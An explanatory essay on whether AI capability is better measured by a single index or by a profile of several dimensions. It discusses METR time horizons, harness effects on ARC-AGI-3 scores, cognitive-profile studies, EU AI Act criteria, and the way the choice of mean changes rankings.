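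A proper test would change one dimension of a model at a time and measure all four. It might look like this:

| Change | What stays the same | Expected effect | Evidence against separate control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips twice as fast | Model, number of reasoning steps, tools, audience | Shorter response time | Accuracy also changes |
| Access to a simulated laboratory | Model, chips, audience | More experiments it can run | It does better on questions answered without the laboratory |
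| Ten times as many people to talk to | Model, chips, tools | More people influenced | Responses slow down or get worse |
| Further training on hard problems | Model size, chips, tools, audience | Higher accuracy with fixed steps | Effect per conversation also rises |

Researchers would test every combination of changes, because the effect of one may depend on another. With two levels of each, there would be 16 conditions per model. They would also need many questions to rule out small side effects. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, using a separate set of 10,000 questions in each of two conditions would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points on the difference in accuracy. Using the same questions in both conditions would usually reduce that margin.

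Changing one dimension seems likely to affect some of the others. A larger audience will probably slow down responses unless the operator adds chips, and training that improves a model's reasoning may also make it more persuasive. Both effects could be one-way. For example, learning to reason better might make a model more persuasive even if talking to more people doesn't improve its reasoning.

To study whether an advantage in one dimension converts into gains in another, the researchers could give identical copies of an AI system different starting advantages in a closed simulation, let them work towards a goal for a month, and then measure all four dimensions again. If the copies that started with faster chips had gained more access and a larger simulated audience than the others, speed would have converted into control and reach. The copies' problem-solving would improve only if the simulation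 allowed them to retrain themselves or train successors.

To establish how the dimensions correlate among AI systems in actual use, researchers would have to measure many models at their developers' usual settings, ideally all released at about the same time. Restricting the release dates would make the sample small. If 40 models showed a correlation of 0.3 between quality and speed, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.56, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

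## Does a profile of several dimensions measure AI capability better than one score?

A capability profile reports several scores, such as speed and accuracy, instead of one total. Even if better models turn out to be faster too, a hospital that needs answers within ten seconds will still want to know both scores. Each score in a profile should pass three tests.

Each dimension in a profile should be definable without mentioning the others. "Seconds from request to answer" passes this test, but "ability to solve hard problems quickly" fails, because a rise could come from either quality or speed. Two testers who follow the same instructions should also get about the same result. Finally, adding the score should improve a prediction or a decision. The number of letters in a model's name is well defined and repeatable, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a model. Psychologists call the improvement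 in prediction from an added measure incremental validity.

### What one score does well

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks using an equation from Ho and colleagues. Its main strength is comparing models that no single test can separate. Ho and colleagues note that two very weak models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and two strong ones would both get nearly full marks on an easy test. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two ends of the scale.

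The index also predicts time horizons better than most individual benchmarks. It accounts for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for the 18 benchmarks that had enough data. One overall score can therefore be more useful than most of the tests it combines.

The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Ho and colleagues' equation fits equally well if someone stretches the scale or moves its zero, so they fixed the scale by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of zero. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. This doesn't make GPT-5 1.66 times as capable, because a different zero would give a different ratio. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that even equal steps on such an index needn't be equal steps in capability. For example, Ho and colleagues estimated that the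 best models gained about 0.55 units a year, which looks like steady progress, but by their own conversion each gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so the same progress looks explosive when measured by time horizon.

The time horizon comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with a success rate of 50 per cent. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that can be written as

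chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR (2026) says that a model's horizon measures how much human labour it can replace, and that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. A four-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can work alone for four hours, as people often assume.

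The horizon also leaves out β. Suppose two models have a horizon of four hours, but β is 1 for one and 0.5 for the other. The first model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, while the second reaches that rate only on tasks that take 15 minutes. This difference would matter to a company that needs reliable work, and reporting the 80 per cent horizon as a second number would show it.

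A single score can be imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an 11-fold range. The human completion times used to calculate it are also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are probably too long, because the people METR timed knew less about each task's context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

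### The model or the model with its equipment?

A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar video games whose rules and goals players have to discover by experiment. A program called a harness shows the model each frame and passes the model's chosen action to the game. On the day of GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

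In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that they still fit. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
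| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference in score between the harnesses ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. Changing the effort level moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores near 100 have little room to rise. How much extra reasoning helps Astra therefore depends on the harness. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

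Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after OpenAI enabled the two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, using only its past moves and brief notes. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it says it uses the same two settings in its own products, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for a customer.

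ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. Both positions seem reasonable. A person whose thoughts vanished after every move would play badly even if she reasoned well, so her score would partly measure that handicap. But excellent notes would reduce the handicap, and deciding what to write down is a skill.

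A model can't play without a harness, so every score measures the model and its harness together. Testers can compare the problem-solving quality of two models only by giving both the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness.

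### What profiles can predict

The best evidence for profiles comes from predicting which questions a model will get right. On each of Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales, a model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In one of their illustrations, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on a scale where the system's ability is only 2. Comparing the averages would lead us to expect success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the question's average demand is 1.25.

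To test such predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The programs averaged 84 per cent on familiar kinds of question, 81 per cent on new tasks and 75 per cent on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar kinds, but scored only 79 per cent on new tasks and 69 per cent on new benchmarks.

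A model's average score gets only 50 per cent on this measure, no better than guessing, because it gives every question the same chance of success. Comparing profiles with that average makes them look better than they are. A single capability number combined with a single difficulty rating for each question, as in Ho and colleagues' method, would do better than guessing. The fair comparison is between 18 ratings per question and one good overall rating. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their scales predicted almost as well as the whole set, so a useful profile may need far fewer than 18 dimensions. Some of the scales, such as how unusual a question is, don't describe mental abilities.

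Predictions were less reliable for the newer reasoning models on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15, the figure fell from 85 per cent on familiar questions to 71 per cent on new benchmarks. That matters because people usually want predictions about the newest models and about work they haven't tried yet.

Profiles have added less when used to choose a system for a job. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimated profiles for six Google and OpenAI models from the models' answers to about 19,500 benchmark questions. They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job, imagined a "robot helper" for each one, and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would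 need most. The researchers combined the profiles with the survey results to score how well each model suited each of 18 activities.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four models had similar, overlapping scores. A manager choosing among the six would have made the same decision from one overall score. Employees gave weight to planning, memory and language in nearly every activity, so the same models ranked highest throughout. The ranking changed mainly for social activities. For building rapport, for instance, GPT-4o mini rose to third.

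A profile might be more useful for deciding which work to give a system. All six models were strong on factual knowledge and language, and weak on planning and reasoning about objects. However, the same level on two scales isn't necessarily equivalent, so comparisons between activities depend partly on how the researchers wrote the scales. The employees also rated how important each capability was, but not how much of it the work required. Booking a meeting room and scheduling an airline's flights both mainly require planning, but a model that can do the first may be unable to do the second. Prunty and colleagues accept that their scores compare systems and don't give a system's chance of success. They haven't yet checked the scores against results from deployments.

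There is evidence for a strong general factor in benchmark scores, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If one model is better than another at nearly everything, a profile of several dimensions will rarely change their ranking, though it can still help predict where the better model will fail.

### Profiles that go beyond cognition

Neither study measured speed, physical control or social reach. Hendrycks and colleagues do include speed but exclude motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts.

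Two other schemes take more account of a system's circumstances. One, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes AI agents by their autonomy (how far they can act without outside direction), efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity (how complicated their aims and plans can be) and generality (the range of tasks they can do). Efficacy comes closest to physical control, since it depends both on how much an agent can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through digital or human intermediaries, or directly on the physical world. Such a profile distinguishes a self-driving taxi, which can do a great deal in the physical world but only one kind of job, from a chatbot without tools, which can discuss almost anything but can't move objects.

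Autonomy and efficacy can be defined separately, because an operator can require a person to approve every action without changing which actions are possible. Goal complexity is harder to separate from problem-solving quality, since solving a hard problem often involves breaking it into a complicated set of smaller aims. The scheme has no separate dimension for speed or for the number of people an agent influences. It is also a framework for thinking about governance, and assessors must assign its levels by judgment, so its repeatability depends on whether different assessors would agree.

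The European Union's AI Act does count people. It places extra duties on general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has capabilities of that kind if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria in Annex XIII. In the text adopted in 2024, these are:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
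- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to
- its impact on the EU market due to its reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

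The annex gives no weights or formula for a total, so it is a full profile. It doesn't mention speed, and it measures reach only by the number of contacts, not by how strongly the model affects each person or how long the effect lasts.

A count of registered users is easy to define and repeat, but it can miss many users. A company with 100,000 employees may count as one business user, and people who download an open model may never register. It is less clear whether the count improves the Commission's decisions, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the reasoning behind it is plausible, because a fault in a model with 100 million users can harm more people than the same fault in a model with 100 users.

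### What happens when someone adds up a profile

Readers often want a total, and the way it combines the scores can decide which system wins. Suppose two invented systems have these scores out of 100:

| | Quality | Speed | Physical control | Social reach | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 5 | 85 | 65 | 42 |
| System B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

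The arithmetic mean is the sum of the four scores divided by four, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. The same scores put System A 10 points ahead on the arithmetic mean and 13 points behind on the geometric mean.

With an arithmetic mean, a strength makes up for a weakness point for point, which is reasonable if the dimensions can replace each other. A very low score reduces a geometric mean much more, so a geometric mean suits work that needs some of every dimension, such as running a laboratory. Control works in much the same way in Luuk's formula for real-world competence. Physical control hardly matters for answering questions online, so it makes sense to give it little or no weight there.

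Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers both means and everything in between:

total = (Σ w · xᵖ)^(1/p)

Each x is a score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. When p is very negative, only the lowest score counts. In the invented example, B overtakes A when p falls just below 0.5. The right value of p depends on the work someone wants done, so no experiment on the two systems could determine it. The choice hardly mattered in the workplace study, where Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first in 17 of 18 activities across a wide range of values.

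The geometric mean has a clear advantage when the dimensions have different units, because changing a unit doesn't change the ranking. Suppose someone reports physical control in units a tenth as large, so that A's 5 becomes 50 and B's 55 becomes 550. B now beats A by 179 to 76 on the arithmetic mean, although neither system has changed. Both geometric means rise by the same factor, to 74 for A and 98 for B.

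A geometric mean is zero if any one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues instead add up their ten ability scores, which gives GPT-4 a total of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a total of 57 per cent. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a geometric mean would put both at zero and hide the progress between them. But a total can hide a serious gap, because a system with full marks on the other nine abilities would score 90 per cent even if it could never learn anything lasting from its work. Few employers would consider a person with that limitation 90 per cent as useful as other colleagues. Reporting the ten scores separately shows both the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and the lack of long-term memory storage.

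### Objections to profiles

A profile has more chances for error than one score because it contains more numbers. If each of ten scores has a 95 per cent interval and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Averaging the ten scores, if they are equally noisy, cuts the random error to about a third of that in a single score.

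Estimating abilities separately can also be difficult, because hard questions tend to require several at once. Prunty and colleagues started with 18 capabilities and dropped two, because the two language models that rated the questions barely agreed on how much those capabilities mattered. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight, since many of them nearly always occurred together. In a test on 20 simulated systems with known abilities, their method recovered relative strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92), but it recovered overall levels well only after they made all the systems share a baseline. With a separate baseline for each system, the correlation between true and estimated levels was only 0.12. A profile can therefore show fairly accurately that a system is better at language than at planning, but be badly wrong about how good the system is overall.

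These are good reasons to keep profiles short, report an interval for every score and merge dimensions that testers can't tell apart, but they don't justify preferring a single number in every case. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't supply information that testers never collected. A user with a ten-second deadline would still need to know a model's speed, however precisely METR had measured its time horizon.

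Developers might also advertise whichever score makes their model look best, and with enough dimensions almost every model would rank first on at least one. If two models were equally good overall and each of ten dimensions were a coin toss between them, each model would have a 99.9 per cent chance of leading on at least one dimension.

Single scores don't prevent this, however. A developer can choose the benchmark, the reasoning effort or, as with ARC-AGI-3, the harness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics were public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Whether there is one score or ten, somebody other than the developer should choose the tests and conditions in advance and publish every result,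 noting any that are missing. A fixed profile may be harder to game than a single score, because a model trained narrowly for one test would probably improve sharply on that test and little on the others.

The most serious objection is that a profile with physical control and social reach mixes facts about a model with facts about its deployment. A company can double a model's users with an advertising campaign, or remove its access to a laboratory in a minute. If such changes count as changes in capability, the word no longer describes the model itself. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, for example, a model that goes from 9,999 business users to 10,000 is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach, even though its parameters are the same.

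A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works needs a measure that leaves out the model's users and laboratories. A regulator needs to include them, because the harm a model does depends on who uses it and what it can operate as well as on how well it reasons. Both can use the same report if it has two separate parts. The first would give the model's accuracy under a fixed harness and a fixed number of reasoning steps. The second would list, with dates, the chips that serve the model, its response time on them, the machines and accounts it can use, and the number of people it talks to. If the deployment changed, only the second part would need updating.

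The separation won't be perfect, because the harness belongs partly to both. The model produces Astra's retained reasoning, but a setting outside the model controls whether Astra can use it. ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both harnesses. This adds a column to its leaderboard, but researchers can compare models on equal terms and customers can see what Astra can do with OpenAI's own settings.
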